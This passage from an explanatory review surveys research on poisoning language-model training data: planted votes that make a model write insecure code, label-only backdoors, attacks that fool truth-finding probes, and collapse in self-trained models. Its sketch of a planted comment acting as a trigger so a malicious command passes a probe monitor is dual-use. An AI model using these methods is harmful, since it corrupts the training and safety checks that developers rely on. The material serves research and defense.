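which is largest at p = ½ and disappears if the model always or never gives the planted answer. In tests GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time. Two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

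Hillel and colleagues then trained Zephyr on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest ordinary feedback. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single votes instead of pairs. Before the attack, the model chose a false statement about the invented creatures over a true one 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% of the time, or 65% with the question added to the prompt. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

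The figure for false financial news, such as a report of a 9% drop in the S&P 500, rose from 34% to 81% on the same kind of test. The researchers also varied the amount of honest feedback and found that the number of poisoned votes mattered much more than their share. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 clean examples, the figure was still 73%. The researchers suggest that honest votes on unrelated topics don't counteract the planted claim.

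These multiple-choice results overstate the attack's effect on ordinary conversation. When the researchers asked open questions about the creatures or the news, the model answered from its prior knowledge, even with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. With 5,000 out of 10,000, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time. Under DPO, the attack on the invented creatures was also weak, at 11% on multiple choice, measured against the untuned model, and 5% on open questions. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, which seems to overstate the DPO result.

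The insecure code result is more worrying. The attacker upvoted Python code that switches off the check on a website's security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. With the standard 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote this flaw into 60% of its solutions to open coding tasks. The model could already write such code, so the attack only had to make it do so more often. This fits Baumgärtner and colleagues' finding that the attack on product mentions needed some existing behavior to amplify.

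The researchers simulated the attack offline, so nobody knows how well it would work against a commercial service that filters or discards votes. But the attack takes only a few hundred prompts and votes.

### A backdoor made of labels

Raters who only classify images can't write prompts or add a trigger to a picture. It was natural to assume that they couldn't plant a backdoor either, since BadNets and its successors changed both the pictures and the labels. Jha, Hayase and Oh, in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed in 2023 that labels are enough. Their method, FLIP, has three steps:

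1. The attacker trains a private model on conventionally poisoned data, with the trigger on some of the pictures, and saves its weights at various points along the way.
2. Starting from saved weights θ, the attacker takes one training step on a batch that includes triggered pictures, arriving at θ′. Then, again from θ, they take a step on the same batch with the clean pictures and adjustable labels, arriving at φ′. They adjust the labels to minimize ‖θ′ − φ′‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖², so that false labels on clean pictures push the model the way triggered pictures would.
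3. The adjusted labels are spread over several classes. The attacker picks the pictures whose labels lean most strongly towards a wrong class and flips them to that class outright.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, flipping 1,000 labels (2%) made the model put 99.4% of pictures with the trigger, a faint wave pattern, into the attacker's class. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. When the trigger was black-and-white patches in the corners, 300 flips were enough to reach 95%. A trigger of three altered pixels mostly failed, reaching 21% with 1,000 flips. The wave pattern was less effective on another type of network, VGG-19, where 1,000 flips reached only 48%.

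Jha and colleagues imagine a group of colluding crowd workers whose false labels blend in with everyone else's mistakes. FLIP doesn't require exact knowledge of the victim's network or data, but these workers must receive the pictures it selects.

They also tested a "student" model that learns from the labels a "teacher" model gives to clean pictures. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 99.8% in the teacher to 0.2% in the student, but an adapted version of FLIP did get through. Labels can therefore carry a backdoor even when a model supplies them, which matters for any plan to replace human raters with AI judges.

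### Three votes per item

The oldest defense is to ask several people and take the majority. If a share ε of the annotators is malicious and each item gets three independent votes, the malicious side wins whenever it holds two or three of them:

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³.

If 5% of annotators are malicious and honest raters are always right, a majority vote among three annotators lets through corrupted labels on 0.725% of items (0.7125% with two malicious votes and 0.0125% with three). A single vote would let through 5%, and five votes would let through 0.12%.

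Random assignment protects even better against a targeted attack. An attacker who needs to flip the labels on 300 particular pictures, as in the corner-patch experiment, can expect to win about two of them. They would need an attack that works with whatever items they happen to win.

The formula already assumes that malicious raters vote together, but it also assumes that each vote is an independent draw from the pool, and account trading undermines that. A man with 40 accounts in a pool of 800 is 5% of the "annotators". If his accounts also tend to be online at the same time and pick up the same batches, all three votes on an item may be his. If a fifth of all items get their three votes from a single source, he wins 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.725% = 1.58% of items, more than twice the 0.725% he would win with independent draws. If every item worked that way, he would win 5%, and the client would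 get no protection from paying for three votes instead of one.

How tasks are assigned matters still more. Where workers can choose their tasks, two accounts are enough to decide the label of any item the attacker chooses, and mislabeling all 300 pictures would take 600 votes. Specialist projects have a similar problem because so few people qualify. If two out of ten experts are corrupt, both sit on 8 of the 120 possible panels of three, or 6.7%.

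Honest raters also make mistakes. Suppose each is wrong a fifth of the time, independently of the others. Majority voting then gets 10.4% of items wrong with no attackers, and 14.5% with 5% malicious raters. Attackers therefore add about 4 percentage points of error, up from 0.7 when honest raters made no mistakes, because one malicious vote can now combine with one honest mistake to form a majority.

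Mistakes that raters share are worse, since extra votes don't correct them. Time pressure, inadequate training and unclear standards for judging their work can all cause such mistakes, and US data workers describe all three in the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. If the guidelines mislead every rater about one kind of item, the panel will agree on the wrong label, and an attacker who knows this can target that kind of item.

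This defense mostly doesn't work for user votes, because only the attacker sees the attacker's prompts. A developer could send a sample to paid raters for a second opinion, but that might not help with the coin trick. When a prompt asks for either of two sentences at random, both are acceptable answers, so an upvote for one isn't clearly a false label.

Firms can also mix in items from a trusted set, a small set whose labels they have verified. A labeler who lies on a random 2% of items has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 50 such checks, since 0.98⁵⁰ is 0.36. But one failure in 50 looks like an honest mistake, and a labeler who lies only when a trigger appears will pass every check that doesn't contain it.

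Monitoring raters more closely can catch a rented account, but it also creates new data that intruders can steal and perhaps use to blackmail the raters. The Mercor breach exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, and at least seven class-action lawsuits followed, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The plaintiffs object to the monitoring as well as the breach. In October 2026, Scale AI also faced accusations of spying on its AI trainers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026).

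### Training that allows for false labels

Some defenses are designed to limit the damage during training when false labels get through. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) train a classifier against a simulated attacker. In each round, the attacker finds the labels with the most influence on the classifier and flips a random few of them, and the classifier takes a training step on the result. Over many rounds, the classifier learns to depend less on any single label. The method held up better than its competitors as the number of false labels grew, but its goal was to protect overall accuracy, which a backdoor leaves nearly unchanged.

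For preference data, the October 2026 paper *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* bases a defense on the same mathematics the attacker uses. In a log-linear model, each flipped label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount of size s = β‖d‖, where d is again the difference between the two answers' features. This size is the same whichever answer the label favors, so a defender can calculate it from data that may already be corrupted, without knowing which labels are false.

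The defender first sets a budget K, the largest number of label flips to guard against. Trim-K ranks the comparisons by s, deletes the top K and runs DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives the highest-ranked ones very little weight. Neither method is designed to identify the flipped labels.

Let N be the number of comparisons and δ the largest s among those that remain. Whichever K labels the attacker chose, the gradient then differs from the gradient on the full, honest data by at most

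B + Kδ / (N − K).

The second term is the maximum damage that the surviving flips can do. B is the harm from discarding good data, and it is at most 4βK/N. Trimming therefore helps only if a few comparisons have much more influence than the others. If all had the same s, deleting K of them would lose information without weakening the attacker.

From this bound the paper derives a limit on how far the trained model can drift from one trained on honest labels, however long training runs. The result rests on several assumptions:

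- The model is log-linear, with fixed features of limited size, which rules out a full language model.
- Training uses all the data at each step, and the weights stay within a bounded region around their starting point.
- The attacker flips labels but adds no comparisons and changes no text.
- K is at least as large as the true number of flips. If it is too small the guarantee fails, and if it is too large the defender discards good data for no benefit.

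The main experiments used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, with 48,000 (30%) flipped. The researchers measured the KL divergence between the resulting policy and one trained on clean data, which is 0 when the two are identical. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest s, Trim-K cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the easiest case for the defense, because Trim-K deleted exactly the corrupted comparisons.

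The gain was much smaller against flips chosen to reach a particular target policy. With a penalty that keeps the weights close to their starting point, the divergence was 0.130, and adding trimming reduced it to 0.118. On smaller attacks, the defense could do more harm than the flips.

The formal limit on drift is far above these measurements. It divides the gradient bound by a measure of how sharply the loss curves, and that measure can be tiny. With 384 features (as in the experiments), β = 1 and only 1% of labels flipped, the limit on divergence after long training is at least about 30.

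Voting and trimming could work together, because voting would leave fewer corrupted labels and so allow a smaller K. If 5% of raters were malicious, they would corrupt about 8,000 of 160,000 comparisons when a single vote decides each one, and about 1,160 when a majority decides. Those are averages that assume raters are assigned at random, but K has to be large enough for the worst case. Even a large K wouldn't protect against the user with the coin, who writes the prompts as well as voting.

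## Can methods that look for truth inside a model be led to the wrong feature?

Yes, and in some experiments adding one sentence to each example was enough to mislead these methods. A developer who doesn't trust human raters can try looking for the right answers inside the model instead. Language models learn a lot about what is true because it helps them predict text, even if they don't always write what is true. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) tries to extract this knowledge by searching a model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading), and internal coherence maximization (ICM) tries to do so by searching for labels that fit together. Both rely on truth standing out in the data, and an attacker may be able to make something else stand out more.

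### Searching for a consistent direction

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced CCS because models trained to please raters can learn errors that the raters don't notice. It has four steps:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One version is true and the other is false.
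2. Feed both versions to the model and record the activations at the last word.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This removes the difference between the two words, which would otherwise be the most obvious pattern.
4. Train a probe, a very small classifier that turns a list of activations φ into a probability p = σ(θ·φ + b). Only θ and b change, and the language model stays as it is.

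If p⁺ is the probe's score for the "Yes" version and p⁻ its score for the "No" version, training minimizes the average over all questions of

loss = [ p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) ]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement would also make this term zero, so the second term, the confidence term, penalizes that.

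Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%.

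The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever choice scored better, though they also sketched a way to choose without labels. If a developer chooses by checking a few answers by hand, an attacker who corrupts that check can invert every answer the probe gives, which is more influence than any single rater has in ordinary RLHF.

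### An opinion fits as well as the truth

Suppose a film review is positive, but the prompt adds that Alice thinks it is negative. A probe that tracks the truth might give 0.9 to "It is positive" and 0.1 to "It is negative". Its loss is (0.9 − 0.9)² + 0.1² = 0.01. A probe that tracks Alice's opinion gives 0.1 and 0.9, and its loss is also 0.01. A probe that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25. Alice's opinion is consistent in the same way as the truth, because she can't think the review is both positive and negative.

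Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can have zero loss whatever rule it uses to sort the questions into two groups. It only has to give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to one group and the reverse to the other. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and a probe can give any of them with zero loss. Their second theorem shows that replacing both of a probe's scores with one minus the score, on any chosen set of questions, reverses the answers to those questions but leaves the loss unchanged. This theorem uses a version of the loss corrected to treat high and low scores alike.

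The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training will find them. A probe as simple as the one in step 4 can't represent most of those sets of answers. In practice, the probe that training finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding features of their own.

The researchers first added the word "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt about a film review. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes learned to detect the added word perfectly. Two simpler methods also sorted the prompts by the added word: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means clustering.

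The Alice experiment is more realistic. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review's sentiment. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's actual sentiment badly. The probes may not have been detecting her opinion itself. Farquhar and colleagues point out that checking whether the same word appeared twice would give identical results. This makes no difference to an attacker, because the added sentence determines the probes' output either way.

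In a third experiment, Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question. The prompt showed her sorting texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then gave the wrong answer on companies while doing well on other topics. This result is the closest to a backdoor because the errors were confined to one topic. PCA and k-means mostly gave correct answers here.

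Probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the information about the reviews was still in the activations. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was also harder to mislead. It resisted the anti-capitalist prompt, and Alice had to repeat her view several times before the methods reliably tracked it.

### Why the most prominent feature wins

CCS's accuracy depends less on the consistency rule than one would expect. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), Schouten and Bloem removed each term of the loss in turn, on five datasets where CCS normally scored 87–100%. Accuracy was still 81–100% without the consistency term, but fell to 60–70% without the confidence term.

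The confidence term rewards scores near 0 or 1. A probe of fixed length gets such scores most easily by pointing in a direction along which the activations vary a lot. That usually helps, because the pairs differ mainly in whether they are true. But anyone who can add another source of variation to the data could lead the probe to that feature instead. Schouten and Bloem propose judging consistency relative to how much the activations vary in each direction. Their version matched CCS's accuracy and no longer depended on the random starting values. It might still find Alice's opinion, though, because that opinion is consistent as well as prominent.

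This may also explain why CCS resisted the wrongly answered questions in Burns and colleagues' test. The same prefix of wrong answers came before every question, so subtracting the averages would have removed much of its effect. An attacker therefore needs text that varies between examples, as Alice's opinion did.

A simplified calculation with PCA gives some idea of how much. Suppose truth shifts the difference between the two activations in each pair by +1 or −1, equally often, which gives a variance of 1. An attacker adds an unrelated feature to a share f of the examples, and it shifts the difference by +a or −a in another direction. Its variance is f·a², so PCA picks the attacker's feature when

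f > 1/a².

A feature twice as strong as truth has to appear in more than 25% of examples, and one three times as strong in more than 11%. Both rates are much higher than the 0.5% of preference labels that reversed a reward model's judgement on triggered prompts. But many more people may be able to add a sentence to the text than to supply preference labels, which come from hired raters.

### Labels that predict one another

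Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, designed ICM to demand more than simple consistency. It works with a pretrained model, one that has only learned to continue text. If D is a dataset in which each example xᵢ has a proposed label yᵢ, its score is

U(D) = α · Σ log P( yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples ) − I(D).

P is the probability the model gives to a label after reading the other examples with their labels. The sum is high when each label is easy to guess from the rest, which suggests that the labels all express a single idea. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem that are both marked true. It is included because labeling everything "true" would also make the labels easy to guess. The weight α starts at 50.

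There are far too many possible labelings to try them all, so ICM builds one up step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, gives it the label that the model considers most likely in light of the others, and resolves any contradictions this causes.
3. If U rises, it keeps the change. If U falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.
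4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, sometimes returning to examples it has already labeled.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels. On checking math solutions, the models reached 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for models trained on the correct labels. On spotting common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On judging which of two chatbot answers was better, models trained on ICM's labels reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on labels from human crowd workers. CCS reached at most 67%, 63% and 53% on the three tasks.

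They also applied the method to a commercial model, using a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of answers. They used these labels instead of human ones to train a reward model and then an assistant. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on math and code. Another Anthropic reward model did the scoring, so the scores measure agreement with that model rather than directly with people.

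ICM may be less dependable than these figures suggest. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran ICM's published code on the chatbot comparisons, and label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They also found that much simpler methods came close to ICM's reported results, and that the consistency rule for the misconceptions task may have leaked information about the correct labels.

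### A preference for the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. They instructed ICM only to judge which poem was better, and its accuracy was no better than chance. The model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun, so ICM had no basis for finding this preference.

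The result shows that ICM can't find an unusual preference without being told about it. Although the word "sun" marked one poem in every pair, ICM didn't sort the poems by it. An attacker may therefore be unable to mislead ICM by adding an arbitrary word to the data, even though adding "Banana" misled CCS. To mislead ICM, the added feature probably has to look like a plausible answer to the question.

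ICM could select labels that follow an expert's opinion instead of the truth. Suppose a dataset holds 100 proposed solutions to math problems, and each prompt says what a professor thinks the answer is. Suppose also that the model can predict each label with probability 0.95 if the labels follow the professor, and 0.8 if they follow the truth. The log probabilities then sum to 100 × log 0.95 = −5.1 for the professor's labels and 100 × log 0.8 = −22.3 for the true ones. The professor names only one answer per problem, so the professor's labels don't contradict each other and I(D) is zero. ICM would therefore prefer the professor's labels, even if many of them are wrong.

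Experiments on political opinions confirm that truth isn't the only coherent pattern ICM can find. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to label survey answers from the point of view of a group named in the prompt, such as Democrats or Republicans. A model given those labels as examples predicted the groups' opinions 81.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% when given real survey answers instead. This is useful if the developer chooses the group, but someone else who can edit the prompt could choose a different one.

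Mahbub and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with others that were equally accurate but less coherent. On two survey datasets, accuracy was about eight points higher with the coherent labels. The same effect could help an attacker, because wrong labels that fit together may influence a model more than scattered mistakes.

### Three harder tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets are too easy. In those datasets, truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lack these advantages and tried CCS, PCA and several other methods on them. They didn't run ICM itself. Instead they used a cheaper relative called bootstrapped few-shot prompting, in which the model labels examples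 and then uses its own labels as a guide for the next round. (Training a model on its own majority answers is a similar idea with risks of its own.)

For the first test, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had to say which of two solutions to a math problem was correct. The researchers added one distracting feature at a time to a randomly chosen solution:

- A sentence saying that a professor had arrived at the same answer cost most methods more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.
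- Extra exclamation points, question marks and periods cost most methods less than 5 points.
- Changing the solution to the past or future tense cost most methods less than 2 points.

The damage depended heavily on which feature Canavan and colleagues added. They suggest that a professor's agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

Salient features also occur without anyone adding them. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. They also asked which comments from news sites were sexually explicit, and most methods detected toxic comments at least as well as explicit ones.

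The second test varied how much of the training set was safe (50%, 99% or 100%). The task was to detect malicious commands in sequences of ten computer commands. Methods were scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a method ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

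When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that used the training set exceeded 0.75. The best result, 0.87, came from a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama that learned from labels on a much easier task, comparing numbers, and never used the skewed data. The same approach reached only 0.67 on the smaller model. Scores were low even with a balanced training set, which Canavan and colleagues attribute to salient features such as the length of the answer.

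Step 3 of CCS suggests why the mix matters. If every claim in the training set is true, the "Yes" version is always true and the "No" version always false. Subtracting the averages then removes the truth along with the words. More generally, if truth shifts an activation by +t or −t and a share s of the claims is true, the variance that remains after the subtraction is

4s(1 − s)t².

With a balanced set this is t², and with s = 0.99 it is 0.04t². A feature only about a fifth as strong as truth could then be picked instead. This can't be the full explanation, though, because when all the math solutions in the training set were wrong, CCS and PCA did at least as well as with a balanced set, which surprised the researchers. Both methods did much worse when all the solutions were correct.

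The third test mixed math solutions with political claims that have no right answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would classify the math with high confidence and the politics with low confidence. None of the label-free methods came close to this, and most classified both with about equal confidence. Bootstrapped prompting classified the politically liberal answers as correct, according to Canavan and colleagues' summary.

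### Partial fixes

One idea is to combine many probes in the hope that at least some track the truth. Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 at a time, giving each a positive or negative weight depending on whether it agreed with the others on most examples. Combinations of PCA directions avoided the political distraction but failed on the news comments. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes handling salient distractions by changing how CCS subtracts the averages, so that similar activations are grouped first and each group is normalized separately. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on the math problems with the professor, accuracy hardly improved.

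A small trusted set could help more if it includes cases where the truth differs from the answer the model should give. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a model to tell allies the value of a secret bit and rivals the opposite. He then trained probes on correctly labeled conversations with allies, where the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same. On conversations with rivals, where the two differ, the probes had an AUROC of 0.006, which means they ranked almost everything backwards. Probes trained on labeled conversations of both kinds scored 1.000, though they also had about twice as much training data, which may explain some of the difference.

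Correct labels can therefore fail in the same way as no labels if the truth and its rival match on every labeled example. To rule out the professor's opinion, a developer would need verified examples in which the professor is wrong. These are easy to collect if the developer already suspects the professor's opinion, but much harder if they don't know which feature to look for.

### What an attacker would have to control

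These experiments are stress tests, not attacks. The researchers chose the distracting features themselves, did not try to hide them, and faced no opponent who adapted to a defense. There appears to be no published attack on CCS or ICM, although one may have come out in the second half of 2026.

The implied threat model is an attacker who wants the method to follow a feature the attacker controls. The attacker needs to know roughly which features are salient in the model, and must be able either to add text to many of the examples or to change the proportions of different kinds of example. They don't need access to any labels, the model's parameters or the training algorithm.

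A company might train a CCS probe on its own logs to spot dangerous commands. An attacker who can write comments in those logs could add "the security lead says this is safe" to some entries and "the security lead says this is dangerous" to others, roughly at random. If the probe learns to follow the security lead's stated opinion, the attacker can later run a malicious command with the "safe" comment attached. The comment then works like a backdoor trigger, and the attacker doesn't have to corrupt any labels because CCS doesn't use them.

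Shifting the mix would usually take more work. To turn a balanced set of 1,000 examples into one that is 99% safe, an attacker would have to add 49,000 safe examples. But real logs already contain very few malicious commands, so the attacker may not have to add anything. Without verified examples to test against, the company might not notice that the probe had failed.

In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with Alice's stated opinion, and in Canavan and colleagues' with the professor, every prompt contained the added opinion. Few attackers could manage that, and neither experiment shows how quickly the effect fades at lower poisoning rates, such as 10% or 1% of prompts. On the other hand, neither team searched for the most effective wording, as a determined attacker would.

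## What goes wrong when a model is trained on its own agreement?

Training a model on its own agreement strengthens whatever answer it already gives most often, whether or not that answer is right. CCS and ICM also rely on consistency, but the model they search stays fixed during the search. Here the model being trained also supplies the pseudo-labels, so an early mistake can affect every later label.

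### Votes from a single model

The best-known method of this kind is test-time reinforcement learning, which *TTRL* (2025) introduced. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the very questions it has to answer, without seeing the correct answers. For each question:

1. The model writes many answers, for example 64.
2. A program extracts the final result from each one, such as the number at the end of a math solution, and takes the most common result as the pseudo-label.
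3. Every answer that matches the pseudo-label earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
4. The training algorithm, usually GRPO, adjusts the model to earn more reward.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives answer A 60% of the time. In a vote of five, A wins with probability

10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68.

So A makes up 60% of the answers but gets 68% of the pseudo-labels. Training on those labels makes A more common, whether or not it is correct, and A then wins even more of the votes.

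Increasing the number of votes from five to 65 raises the chance that the leading answer, A, wins to about 95%. If A is wrong, the correct answer's chance of becoming the pseudo-label falls from 32% to 5%. Because all the votes come from the same model, adding more doesn't help as it would on a panel of human raters.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove that more votes remove only one of two kinds of error. Suppose the model gives the right answer 60% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Then 39% of the pseudo-labels are wrong with five votes and 23% with 65, and no number of votes brings the figure below 20%, the share of questions the model usually gets wrong. They also propose a training method that makes more cautious updates when the votes are split,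 which matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. But it can't help when the model is confidently wrong, because a lopsided vote looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Only an outside check, such as a few labels or a proof, can distinguish the two cases.

Researchers have since tried many other ways of counting the votes, but most still depend on how often an answer appears, according to *MS-TTRL* (2026). *CoRE* (2026) says the counting rule determines what the model can learn, because the model gets no other supervision. An attacker therefore has reason to target the counting rule as well as the questions.

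### How far the leader can pull ahead

The formula for the ideal policy in RLHF also applies when a model is trained on its own agreement. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) use it in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* to work out where the process ends. Answers that match the leading answer earn 1 and the rest earn 0, so the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the leading answer by exp(1/β). With β at 1, one round would raise the leading answer's probability from 60% to 80%, and two more would raise it to 92% and then 97%.

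Real training moves only part of that distance in each round, but in the same direction. He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's share approaches 100% as long as it keeps its lead and every update increases its share. They call this sharpening. It improves a model where its most common answers are mostly right and makes it worse where they are mostly wrong.

Some methods reward the model for being confident instead of taking a vote. One of them, Intuitor, gives a higher reward the further the model's probabilities for the next word are from all being equal. A confident model can still be wrong, so these methods have the same basic weakness as voting.

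Confidence rewards also have their own weaknesses. He et al. compared majority voting with four of them. One multiplies the probabilities of every word in an answer. If each word has a probability of 0.9, a ten-word answer scores 0.35 and a fifty-word answer scores 0.005, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others reward low average uncertainty per word, and the model learned to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict. Models trained with majority voting or the fourth reward, which Intuitor uses, got worse more slowly.

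### Early gains, later collapse

All of these failures can happen without an attacker. In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 math problems, using majority votes as the reward. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the correct answers. At first, the majority-vote model did at least as well as the copy on three sets of competition problems. Then its accuracy fell while its agreement with itself kept rising.

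The researchers tried to prevent this collapse by varying four settings for each of the five rewards, but nearly every version eventually got worse. Even the most stable lasted only about 1,000 training steps, or four passes over the data.

Training stability depended heavily on the number of problems. The team trained the model on random subsets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more the model became less accurate as it learned to agree with itself. When the team repeated the test with three random seeds, this collapse happened in every run on 512 problems and in none on 32. Training on a test set of 40 problems also worked well, which may be why the method looked so promising in early papers.

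A stranger result came from training on 32 problems that the researchers picked because the model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, their pseudo-labels were all wrong, yet the model had improved on two other sets of problems. He et al. suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. The model trained on 32 problems had indeed moved about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512. That would explain why the wrong labels did little damage, but not why the model improved. They also suggest that sharpening carries over to new problems and helps where the model already favors the right answer.

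A model's starting ability matters too. In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes with TTRL. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 58.2% to 73.6% on a standard math test, almost matching the 73.8% it reached when trained on correct answers. The 0.5-billion-parameter model fell from 23.4% to zero, although training on correct answers raised it to 33.8%. The smaller model's sampled answers to a question often didn't include a correct one, so the vote often couldn't select one.

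A low starting score doesn't always lead to collapse, though. The model with 1.5 billion parameters started at 3.8% and reached 53.6%. Perhaps it could already solve many of the problems but didn't give its answers in the expected form.

Roy and colleagues also found that the smallest model did worse as they added harder problems to its training set. This suggests a crude attack on availability, in which someone floods the system with questions that are too hard for it. The questions could be genuine, so a filter for malicious content would let them through.

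### Why more questions can be worse

Sharpening happens to one question at a time, so it doesn't explain why a larger set of questions leads to collapse. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) proposes that the cause is a direction of change in the model's parameters shared by all the questions. Some parameter changes affect only a few questions, but others, such as a slight bias toward the answer "yes", push every answer the same way. In the most extreme collapses, the model gives the same answer to every question.

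Take a set of yes-or-no questions with three votes each. If the model says yes with probability p, training pushes the log odds of yes by an average amount proportional to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Suppose p is 60% for half the questions and 40% for the other half. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel out in any parameter that all the questions share. Now suppose random variation in the votes has given the model a slight bias toward yes, so that p is 62% for the first half and 42% for the second. The pushes become +0.057 and −0.039, which no longer cancel, so the bias grows.

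This only happens while the model is undecided, with p between 21% and 79%. If p is 90% for half the questions and 10% for the others, a small bias toward yes produces a net push back toward no.

The outcome depends on which process is faster. Parameters that affect a single question learn only when that question comes up, so with more questions, each one stays undecided for longer. Shared parameters learn from every question, and their speed doesn't depend on how many there are. A larger set therefore gives the bias more time to grow before the answers become firm. Ding estimates that collapse begins at about

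N = log(1/δ) / ( λ² · log(F*/F₀) ) questions.

Here δ is the size of the initial bias, λ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each question, F₀ is the push at the start of training, and F* is the largest possible push, 0.096. In simulations with λ at 0.1 and the model leaning 62% toward one answer on each question, the threshold was 536 questions. That is close to the 512 problems in He and colleagues' experiment, but the match means little because Ding chose the value of λ. When training collapsed in the simulations, the model agreed with itself 99.9% of the time, while its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

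A test on a small neural network gives better evidence about the cause. The network had to pick which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. Ding built one version in which swapping the groups always reverses the answer, so it could not have a general bias toward yes. That version never collapsed. Collapse returned when Ding restored a parameter that shifts every answer the same way, and it was more common when the parameter was stronger.

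The theory is less useful for predicting whether a given network will collapse. Forecasts based on the network before training were right 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. When Ding also rewarded the network for a balanced mix of yes and no answers, it stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned another rule unrelated to the task. Ding has not tested the theory on pretrained language models.

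Ding's paper doesn't include an attacker, but its formula suggests what one might do. An attacker could submit many questions on which the model is undecided, all leaning slightly toward the same answer. This would increase both the number of questions and the initial bias, though the bias matters less because it appears only inside a logarithm.

### An attacker who only writes prompts

If a company runs TTRL on its users' questions, anyone who can submit a prompt can influence the training. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who can only submit prompts. They can't cast votes or set rewards, and they don't know the model's parameters.

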